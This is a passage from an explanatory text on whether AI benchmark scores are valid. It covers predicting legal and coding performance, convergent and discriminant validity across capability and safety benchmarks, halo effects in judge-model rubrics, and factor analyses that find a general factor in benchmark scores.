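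A better comparison uses groups that the construct and a likely confound would rank in opposite orders. To test a judge model, for instance, a researcher could compare short correct proofs with long flawed ones. If the judge scores the short proofs higher, a preference for longer answers cannot be the reason. The groups should also be close to the cases that matter in practice, since a benchmark that separates tiny models from large ones may be useless for choosing between two leading models.

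### From legal exams to court cases

Legal exams are a natural case for testing criterion validity (how well a score predicts outside performance), because people often take a model's exam results as evidence that it can do legal work.

Han and colleagues used 861 exam questions from the United States, China, Britain and Australia. For the outside measure, they took 56 Chinese judgments, removed identifying details, and wrote 276 prompts about the legal issues in them. Each issue appeared twice, once with an instruction to support the court's treatment and once to oppose it. The model had to choose suitable legal authorities from memory and apply them to the facts provided. GPT-5.5 scored the case answers on whether the authorities were relevant, whether the answer kept to the facts and instructions, and whether the argument was sound.

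Across the 28 models and settings, exam and case scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.93) and a Spearman correlation of 0.71 (0.40 to 0.89). Exam scores predicted case scores fairly well over this range of models. Part of the association comes from one very weak model, LLaMA 3.1 8B. Recalculating the Pearson correlation from the published averages without it gives about 0.72.

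LLaMA 3.1 8B had a far greater effect in a smaller analysis of C-Eval, a general Chinese exam benchmark. Among 14 models, C-Eval had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with case scores, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.07. Without that model, the Pearson correlation fell to −0.52, so C-Eval would not have helped anyone choose among the stronger models. The correlation for the Chinese legal exam fell less in the same analysis, from 0.83 to 0.62.

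The case scores also need to be valid, but the evidence for this is weaker. The automatic scores correlated 0.91 with human scores on individual exam answers, but only 0.31 with the average of two practising lawyers' scores on individual case answers. GPT-5.5 at high effort ranked first on the cases by the automatic scores and ninth by the lawyers' scores. The judge model was from the same family as GPT-5.5, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the models' names could not rule out a preference for its own style. When human scores are used for both exams and cases, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.70 between the two, but this figure is rough too because the lawyers scored only ten of the 276 prompts.

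The cases also differ from legal practice because the models could not look up a statute, read the whole file or ask the client for missing facts, as a lawyer can.

### Prediction beyond general ability

A benchmark can predict an outside result simply because stronger models tend to do better at everything. To have what psychologists call incremental validity, it must also add information beyond what general benchmarks and model size provide.

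Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that require unstated knowledge. They gave 23 models four popular commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of those benchmarks, and eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what somebody falsely believes. The benchmarks mainly predicted performance on reasoning about false beliefs and on a task about the physical consequences of actions, and they correlated negatively with some of the other tasks. On average, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed by six places from its rank on one of the other tasks.

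No correlation remained statistically significant after adjustment for model size, family and general benchmark scores, though with so few models, this analysis could have missed real effects. In a separate test, commonsense scores improved predictions for unfamiliar model families on a few tasks, most clearly the same two. Repairing the benchmarks did not reliably improve their predictions. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated 0.88 with the false-belief task, while a paraphrased version correlated only 0.35. The outside tasks were also short multiple-choice tests, so the study is better evidence about transfer between tests than about performance in practical work.

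### Coding benchmarks and real projects

Software development provides outcomes closer to real work, such as whether a project's maintainers merge a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, instead counts a problem as solved if the proposed change passes automated tests.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions were a noisy criterion, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to account for this. After this adjustment, success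 rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than under the automated tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

This is good evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model solves 60% of real problems, but weaker evidence about whether the benchmark ranks models correctly. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human programmers normally do, and the newest model dates from 2025.

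In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied whether a higher benchmark score leads to more completed work. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared changes in their results with changes among 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally on the same days.

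Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also looked at five other occasions when developers chose to move to newer models. Those developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

However, the merge rate had little room to improve, because about 95% of pull requests were already being merged. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. A merge therefore mostly shows that a developer was satisfied, and a better model could have saved time or produced better code without changing the merge rate. The share merged within an hour, about three-quarters, had more room to rise and did not change either, but the interval for the change ran from −5.8 to 5.8 points. Hua suspects that developers mostly gave the models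 tasks that older models could already handle. If so, SWE-Bench Pro could measure ability on hard problems well and still poorly predict how much a new model will help with everyday ones.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found a benefit using an outcome with more room to vary. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks with one of 13 models, and each year of model progress cut the time they took by 8%. The gains were smaller for tasks that required the model to use tools. Merali related time savings to progress over time and to training compute. This supports the claim that newer models help people more, but it does not establish that a benchmark score predicts how much more.

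## Testing whether scores agree and differ where they should

Outcomes such as merged pull requests are scarce and hard to interpret, so researchers more often compare benchmarks with one another. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity) and agree with each other more than either agrees with knowledge benchmarks (discriminant validity).

Psychologists usually rejected a test for correlating too weakly with other measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test can also fail by correlating too strongly with measures of something else. Their classic case is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used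 different kinds of task. Social intelligence may exist, but these correlations were no evidence that the test measured it separately from general mental ability.

### Two abilities and two formats

Test scores can be affected by both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method of measuring it, such as multiple-choice questions. If two benchmarks use the same format, models that handle the format well will do better on both, and the scores will correlate even if the abilities being tested are unrelated. Psychologists call this a method effect.

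A single correlation cannot separate a method effect from a real link between abilities. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The matrix below is an invented example for four benchmarks. In the free-response format, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing an option. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

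| | Reasoning, multiple-choice | Knowledge, multiple-choice | Reasoning, free-response | Knowledge, free-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple-choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple-choice | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Reasoning, free-response | 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| Knowledge, free-response | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.42 | (0.86) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Tests of the same ability in different formats should correlate substantially. Here the figures are 0.70 for reasoning and 0.68 for knowledge, which is evidence of convergent validity.
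2. Those two correlations should exceed the ones between tests that share neither ability nor format, which are 0.30 and 0.28.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between tests that share only a format, which are 0.45 and 0.42.
4. The abilities should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever formats the tests use. Checking this takes at least three abilities, because two abilities have only one relationship between them.

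The invented benchmarks meet the first three requirements. They also show a modest method effect, since reasoning and knowledge scores correlate about 0.15 higher when the two tests share a format than when they don't.

Real tests often do worse. In the matrices Campbell and Fiske collected from published psychology, sharing a method usually affected correlations more than sharing a trait did. They thought this had escaped notice because researchers tended to publish single encouraging correlations without the others needed to interpret them.

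### Correcting for unreliable scores

Two tests of the same ability can also correlate weakly because their scores are noisy. If researchers know how reliable each test is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.80. If both benchmarks are supposed to measure reasoning, the higher figure is evidence for their validity, because much of their apparent disagreement was noise. If one is supposed to measure reasoning and the other knowledge, it is evidence against their validity, because they overlap more than the raw correlation suggested.

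One matrix that Campbell and Fiske discuss comes from a test of mechanical and electrical facts that used both verbal and pictorial questions. The right-hand column below shows the published figures after the correction.

| What the two tests share | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical content | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Electrical content | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Verbal format | 0.63 | 0.79 |
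| Pictorial format | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Neither (mechanical verbal, electrical pictorial) | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Neither (electrical verbal, mechanical pictorial) | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Before correction for random error, the electrical tests seem to agree with each other much less than the mechanical tests do. The correction removes that gap, which came from the lower reliability of the electrical tests. The tests still fail the third requirement, because tests that share a format correlate more than tests that share content. Format affects scores consistently, so correcting for random error does not remove its effect.

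Schumacker also warns in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction doesn't improve the tests or their power to predict anything, and that corrected figures aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones and shouldn't be used in significance tests. The result also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. A model may give almost identical answers when somebody reruns a benchmark, but score quite differently on a new sample of similar items. In that case, using only the reliability between reruns would leave most of the noise uncorrected.

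In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend building the correction into the matrix by measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations between the underlying variables, and then testing Campbell and Fiske's requirements statistically. More complex models are meant to split every score into a trait part and a method part, but Marsh and colleagues note that these often fail to give usable estimates, even on simulated data designed to suit them.

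### Fifty-six benchmarks

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues carried out the largest test of this kind on language models. They could not build a full multitrait-multimethod matrix because existing benchmarks did not cover every ability in every format. Instead, they tested whether benchmarks for the same concept agreed with one another, and whether they agreed more than benchmarks for different concepts did.

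Of the 56 benchmarks, 17 were for capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and 39 were for safety (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). Desai and colleagues based these labels on phrases in the benchmarks' own papers and on the categories of HELM, an earlier large collection of benchmark results. The labels are broad; "unsafe behaviour", for example, includes a test of knowledge useful for making weapons and a test of whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

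Eight benchmarks were unsuitable for ranking models. On four, the gap between the best model and the median model was under 5% of the possible range. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than they did in HELM, apparently because the models had trouble with the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, called for a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 items required two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52 items. Because the comparison with HELM used only three models, it could have missed smaller problems in the remaining 48 benchmarks.

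For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of the 53 models. They averaged the correlations separately for pairs meant to measure the same concept and pairs meant to measure different concepts, and resampled by model family to get margins of error.

They also compared benchmarks item by item, using the 37 that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair, they hid 20% of the results and tried to predict them from the rest with two statistical models, one that gave each language model a single trait score for both benchmarks and one that gave it a separate score for each. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, a single score should predict the hidden results about as well as two.

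The measure of prediction was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The table shows how much AUC rose on average when each benchmark had its own trait score, so higher figures mean the benchmarks in a pair are less alike.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate trait scores |
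|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Reasoning and knowledge

Capability benchmarks generally agreed with one another, but those for different capabilities agreed about as closely as those for the same capability. Excluding summarization, the average correlations for the two groups differed by less than 0.01. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark was therefore about as good a predictor of its rank on a typical knowledge or comprehension benchmark as of its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

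The item-level results mostly agree. If these tests clearly separated reasoning from knowledge, pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark would gain most from separate trait scores, but they gained less than pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Pairs of knowledge benchmarks gained almost nothing, which makes them a tighter group. This might be because knowledge is somewhat distinct, but it could also be because all four knowledge benchmarks in this analysis were multiple-choice, while the reasoning benchmarks used several formats.

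Summarization was the only capability that the scores distinguished from the others, and the scoring method may explain this too. Both summarization benchmarks score an answer by counting the word pairs it shares with a reference summary, a rule no other benchmark in the set uses.

These results count against treating a reasoning score and a knowledge score as two separate findings about a model. They are weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because Desai and colleagues allowed only five tokens for an answer to a multiple-choice item. An ordinary model therefore could not work through a logic puzzle in writing before choosing. Reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart on harder problems that models can work out at length.

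The models also ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and such large differences in size tend to raise all the correlations. Campbell and Fiske warned that the choice of test-takers affects every number in a matrix.

### Safety concepts

Benchmarks for the same safety concept agreed much less than benchmarks for the same capability, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near zero or negative. Separate trait scores also improved item-level predictions more for pairs measuring the same safety concept (0.032) than for pairs measuring the same capability (0.012). The difference in correlations was larger among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than among earlier ones (0.21), so old, weak models do not explain it.

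Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate slightly more with capability than with other safety concepts. The average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04, but the tendency can still matter for particular benchmarks. WMDP tests weapons-related knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so models that know more can answer more of them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues scored each refusal as a wrong answer. A model can therefore get a low score, which looks safe, either because it doesn't know the answers or because it won't give them.

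Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks showed the clearest separation. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests and give models credit for declining them. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that may look harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and give models credit for answering. Designers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark.

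Model rankings on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other. Pairs that mixed the two kinds of benchmark also gained far more from separate trait scores than any other combination of concepts. Part of that gain results from the method itself, because a single trait score cannot represent two benchmarks when higher scores on one go with lower scores on the other.

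The correlation of −0.42 suggests that a general readiness to refuse affects scores on both kinds of benchmark, but much of the variation in each ranking is independent of the other. If the correlation were −1, this readiness would explain both rankings, and the two kinds of benchmark would give the same information with the order reversed. Some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and finding them requires both kinds of benchmark.

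### When the format matters more than the concept

Desai and colleagues first looked for method effects among benchmarks of race and gender bias. If these benchmarks measure gender bias and racial bias, two different benchmarks of gender bias should agree more than the gender and race versions of one benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks for the same group must have been 0.28 or less.

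Versions of the same bias benchmark agreed with each other, but different bias benchmarks hardly did. A general tendency towards bias, affecting race and gender alike, could explain the agreement between versions, but it should also make different benchmarks agree. A developer who improves a model's score on one benchmark therefore has little reason to expect improvement on the others.

The second test covered benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Desai and colleagues tried to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two were meant to measure the same concept and whether they used the same scoring format. The formats were multiple-choice, free response with exact matching, and free response scored by a judge model. Both factors helped predict the correlation, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275, against 0.138 for concept). When the researchers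 distinguished only between scoring by a judge model and all other scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped (−0.058).

The effect of judge models is hard to isolate in these figures because concept and format barely vary independently. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge model, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The judge-scored benchmarks may therefore agree closely because they all measure refusal, rather than because a judge model scores them.

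The one exception is a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, a set of safety tests. It ranked models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks did than like the refusal benchmarks did. That is consistent with a method effect, but changing the format also changed the task. A model that picks the safer of two options might still comply with a harmful request.

One judge's preferences do not seem to explain these results. When Desai and colleagues rescored four of the benchmarks with a different judge model, their main results changed by at most 0.06. The two judges could still share preferences, which this check would not detect.

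### Does BBQ measure bias?

The same correlations can help identify what a benchmark measures. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias whose items describe a situation and ask a question about it. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The text gives no way to tell, so the correct choice is "not answerable". Other items contain the information needed to answer.

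A model may choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it fails to detect that the text doesn't give the answer. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report its accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake. An earlier analysis of HELM results had grouped BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests, so Desai and colleagues tested whether "reasoning" was a better label for BBQ accuracy than "bias".

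Their relabelling test has three steps:

1. Average the correlations between BBQ accuracy and the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring minus signs.
2. Do the same for BBQ accuracy and the other bias benchmarks.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose BBQ correlated 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 with three reasoning benchmarks, and 0.50, −0.30 and 0.25 with three bias benchmarks. Without the minus sign, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.35, and the result would be the difference, 0.15. The test ignores minus signs because a strong negative correlation also shows that two measures are related. Desai and colleagues take this principle from Rönkkö and Cho's *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (2022).

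The actual result was also 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. It was positive among both older models (0.12) and newer ones (0.18). A similar test on a fairness benchmark from the DecodingTrust collection gave 0.14 in favour of "knowledge" over "bias". In that benchmark, models predict whether a person with certain characteristics earns more than $50,000 a year, and they score worse if their answers differ by race or gender. A model that encodes more information about real income inequalities may show larger differences and so get a worse score. To check that the test does not simply favour capability labels, Desai and colleagues applied it to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. All three capability labels they tried fitted much worse than the original label, with results between −0.62 and −0.52.

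The evidence that BBQ accuracy tracks capability is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the capability is reasoning specifically. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked the models so similarly that "general capability" might be an equally good label. The other bias benchmarks also agree so little with one another that it would be hard for any bias benchmark to correlate more strongly with them than with capability benchmarks. BBQ could measure one kind of bias well and still correlate weakly with tests of other kinds.

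Even so, a rise in BBQ accuracy is poor evidence that a model has become less biased, since better reading comprehension could produce the same rise. This matters because developers rely on the benchmark. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Separate criteria in a judge's rubric

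Discriminant validity can also fail inside a single benchmark. Judge models often score answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, and readers may treat the scores for "correctness" and "style" as separate findings. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores are in fact separate.

Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. They had four judge models rate the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They instructed the judges not to let one criterion influence another.

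The Spearman correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This is surprising for a pair such as completeness and conciseness, since adding detail often makes an answer more complete but less concise. With correlations this high, the five scores provide little more information than one.

Since 1920, psychologists have used the term "halo effect" for a similar problem, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating of that person. In an example from Campbell and Fiske, people's ratings of their peers' intelligence and effort correlated at 0.66, but objective measures of the same two qualities correlated at only 0.10. Comparing the two methods showed that the raters had probably exaggerated the link.

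Feuer and colleagues had no second method of that kind, so their correlations alone cannot show how much of the overlap comes from the judges. Some of the overlap may be real, because the models in that part of the study ranged from a tiny one released in 2022 to GPT-4, and the better models may have been better on most criteria. The rubric may also have added to the overlap, because it included guidance to judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Checking facts independently and counting words would show whether those two scores can be separated.

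Asking for all five ratings in one response could also have produced a halo effect. Feuer and colleagues checked this by having the judge rate some criteria one at a time. The scores changed a great deal, but the order of the models stayed largely the same, so asking for the ratings together was probably not the main cause.

They also examined whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their ratings on the five criteria. They fitted equations that predicted the verdict from the ratings, allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The equations left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. For QwQ and DeepSeek, the two open-weight judges, the unexplained share was lower when they wrote out reasoning first.

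Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as a failure to follow the rubric. That is probably right for the worst cases, but the figures overstate the problem. The rubric required judges to weight the criteria differently for different kinds of request, so a single equation would not fit even a judge that followed it perfectly. Technical failures also contributed, because the researchers could not extract 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's ratings, depending on the setting, and recorded "no preference" instead.

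Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into a ranking with a method based on Elo ratings, which estimate players' strength from wins and losses. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in overall results. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. But combining hundreds of verdicts is supposed to reduce noise, so a very good fit at this stage is not in itself a fault. Readers may, however, mistake a stable ranking for evidence that the judge applied the five criteria separately.

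### When a construct has several parts

Two benchmarks can agree weakly even if neither is bad. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of a trait fail to agree. Both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing.

Desai and colleagues suggest that safety may consist of several properties that vary independently and depend on the task, the user and the standards of the people judging. They compare it to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs. The signs need not correlate for the total to be useful, because each one matters to the baby's health in its own right.

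This is a good defence of the benchmarks but not of the way people usually report them. If bias has several independent parts, a test of one part provides little evidence about the rest. A developer who defends BBQ as a measure of stereotyping in ambiguous situations, for example, could not use it alone to support a claim about bias in general. The defence also predicts that two benchmarks designed to measure the same part should agree, which researchers can test. If they don't, the problem probably lies in the benchmarks or in the definition of that part.

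### When abilities really do go together

One defence of capability benchmarks is that reasoning and knowledge scores rise together because models have a real general ability. Discriminant validity allows different abilities to be correlated. Desai and colleagues did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing concepts, though they suggest doing so in future work.

General ability can explain why reasoning benchmarks correlate with knowledge benchmarks, but not why they correlate no more strongly with one another. If models also had a distinct reasoning ability, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly because both would measure it. Either the reasoning benchmarks in this set measure little beyond general ability, or they test such different kinds of reasoning that the label does not describe anything they have in common. The second explanation is plausible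 because the set includes grade-school mathematics, legal arguments and matching duplicate entries in a database.

The apparent general ability may also not be an ability. In the test of mechanical and electrical facts, one estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor and only about 11% to the difference in content. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that the general factor could be competence gained from working in an industrial shop. But since every question was multiple-choice, it could equally be motivation or skill at taking tests. For language models, skill at following instructions about the answer format could similarly produce a general factor.

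Campbell and Fiske, like Messick, thought that what counts as irrelevant depends on the tester's purpose. A response habit that one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure, so Marsh and colleagues recommend analysing traits and methods on equal terms.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need benchmarks that vary ability and format independently, such as the same reasoning and knowledge problems in both multiple-choice and free-response versions. Campbell and Fiske also advised including traits that theory predicts to be unrelated, because a correlation between those would point to an effect of the method. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models in *Coordinates of Capability*, but they exclude arithmetic, formal logic and code, which leaves out many of the best-known reasoning benchmarks.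 As an easier first step, anyone designing a new benchmark can run it on some of the models whose scores Desai and colleagues have published and see which existing benchmarks it most resembles.

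## Factor analysis and the general factor in benchmark scores

Twenty benchmarks have 190 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains them together using a few unobserved variables, called factors. It grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, g, explained this pattern. Benchmark scores show the same pattern, often more strongly, so researchers have also looked for a general factor in them, a single factor positively linked to every score. They usually find one, but it is much less clear whether it is an ability.

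### From correlations to loadings

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then assume that every score has the same make-up:

score = loadings × factors + error

In matrix form this is x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one model's scores, f is its level on each factor, and L is the table of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor is linked to each score. The remainder, e, covers random noise and anything peculiar to one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the parallel with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive. The method requires test-takers whose scores differ, but it doesn't require them to think alike.

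We can't observe f directly, so we have to estimate the loadings from the correlations. If two benchmarks have only f in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A third benchmark with a loading of 0.6 would correlate 0.54 with the first and 0.48 with the second.

We can also calculate the loadings from the correlations. If the correlations are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, the first benchmark's loading is √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9. With more benchmarks, usually no set of loadings fits perfectly, so software searches for the set whose products come closest to the observed correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains. In this example the shares are 81%, 64% and 36%, so the factor explains about 60% of the variance on average.

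### How many factors, and which ones

Extra factors always improve the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is parallel analysis, which relies on eigenvalues. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variance lies along one direction in the data, and the eigenvalues of a correlation table add up to the number of benchmarks. Since even random numbers can produce large eigenvalues, researchers generate many random tables of the same size as the real one. They keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for leading models, reports a first eigenvalue of 9.53, where random data would rarely exceed 1.79. No other eigenvalue passed this test, so the rule supports one factor.

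When there are several factors, the data do not determine which ones to report. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks correlate 0.80 with each other, two knowledge benchmarks do the same, and every reasoning benchmark correlates 0.60 with every knowledge benchmark. Two different sets of loadings reproduce these figures equally well:

| | General factor | Contrast factor | or: Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
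| Each reasoning benchmark | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Each knowledge benchmark | 0.84 | −0.32 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

The general factor on the left holds 87.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, while the mostly-reasoning and mostly-knowledge factors on the right hold half each. Moving from one description to the other is called rotation, and researchers generally choose a rotation that makes each benchmark load strongly on few factors. Some rotations also allow the factors to correlate. With one of these, each benchmark in this example could load 0.89 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors would have a correlation of 0.75. The loadings would no longer show a general factor, but the high correlation between the factors would contain the same information.

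Many studies of language models use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum, and so on. Kearns points out that it has no error term, which amounts to assuming that no benchmark's wording or format has any effect of its own. Leaving out the error term also changes the percentage of variance explained. If five benchmarks all correlate 0.50 with one another, a single factor explains 50% of the total variance and 100% of the shared variance, while the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.50) / 5 = 60% of the total.

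### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out the first study of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56. Using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, they extracted three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the total variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

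Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic", but the evidence for a separate reasoning factor is thin. Two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next-highest model scored 1.04 and most scored below zero. Those two models account for more than three-quarters of the variance in the published reasoning scores. The factor could therefore represent anything that set them apart from the other 27, including how OpenAI trained them to follow instructions. Tests of truthfulness, social bias and toxic language all loaded above 0.8 on the reasoning factor. The language modelling factor may partly be a method effect, since at least three of its four main tasks were scored on how well a model predicts text, unlike the question-answering tasks.

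The factor model also fitted the correlations poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected with such a small sample. They checked the result with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and it grouped the tasks similarly. This agreement supports the statistical result, but both analyses used the same 29 language models, so the check could not show whether the factors would appear in other language models.

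In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023; revised journal version 2024), Ilić and Gignac used a far larger sample of 591 models. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with an average of about 0.45 to 0.50 between mental tests in people.

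The planned factor model, with four abilities beneath a general one, failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest this happened because the tests did not group as expected. HellaSwag, in which a language model chooses how an everyday scene continues, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, both mathematical, but 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading.

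Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac then tried a model in which every test loads on a general factor and the reading and knowledge tests also load on a smaller factor of their own. It fitted acceptably once they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the total variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They chose this model after seeing others fail, so it needs confirmation on new data.

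Ilić and Gignac suggested some reasons why the factor is stronger in language models than in people. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so benchmark scores contain little of the random error that weakens correlations. When they looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, with none of the spatial puzzles that human test batteries include. They left open whether the factor is general intelligence or general achievement, since a model may do well because its training covered similar material.

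More recent analyses mostly find one large factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance.

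Benchmark scores also show smaller patterns besides the general factor. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, two numbers per model worked best for predicting missing scores. The first tracks general capability and correlates positively with 131 of the benchmarks, while the second separates benchmarks by subject. Epoch AI, a research group, combines 39 benchmarks into an index with one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out a framework of this kind, describes one number as incomplete. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI removed the main dimension from its data and found that the next one was a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models, strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics.

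The headline percentages need some care, because the studies did not all calculate the same thing:

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
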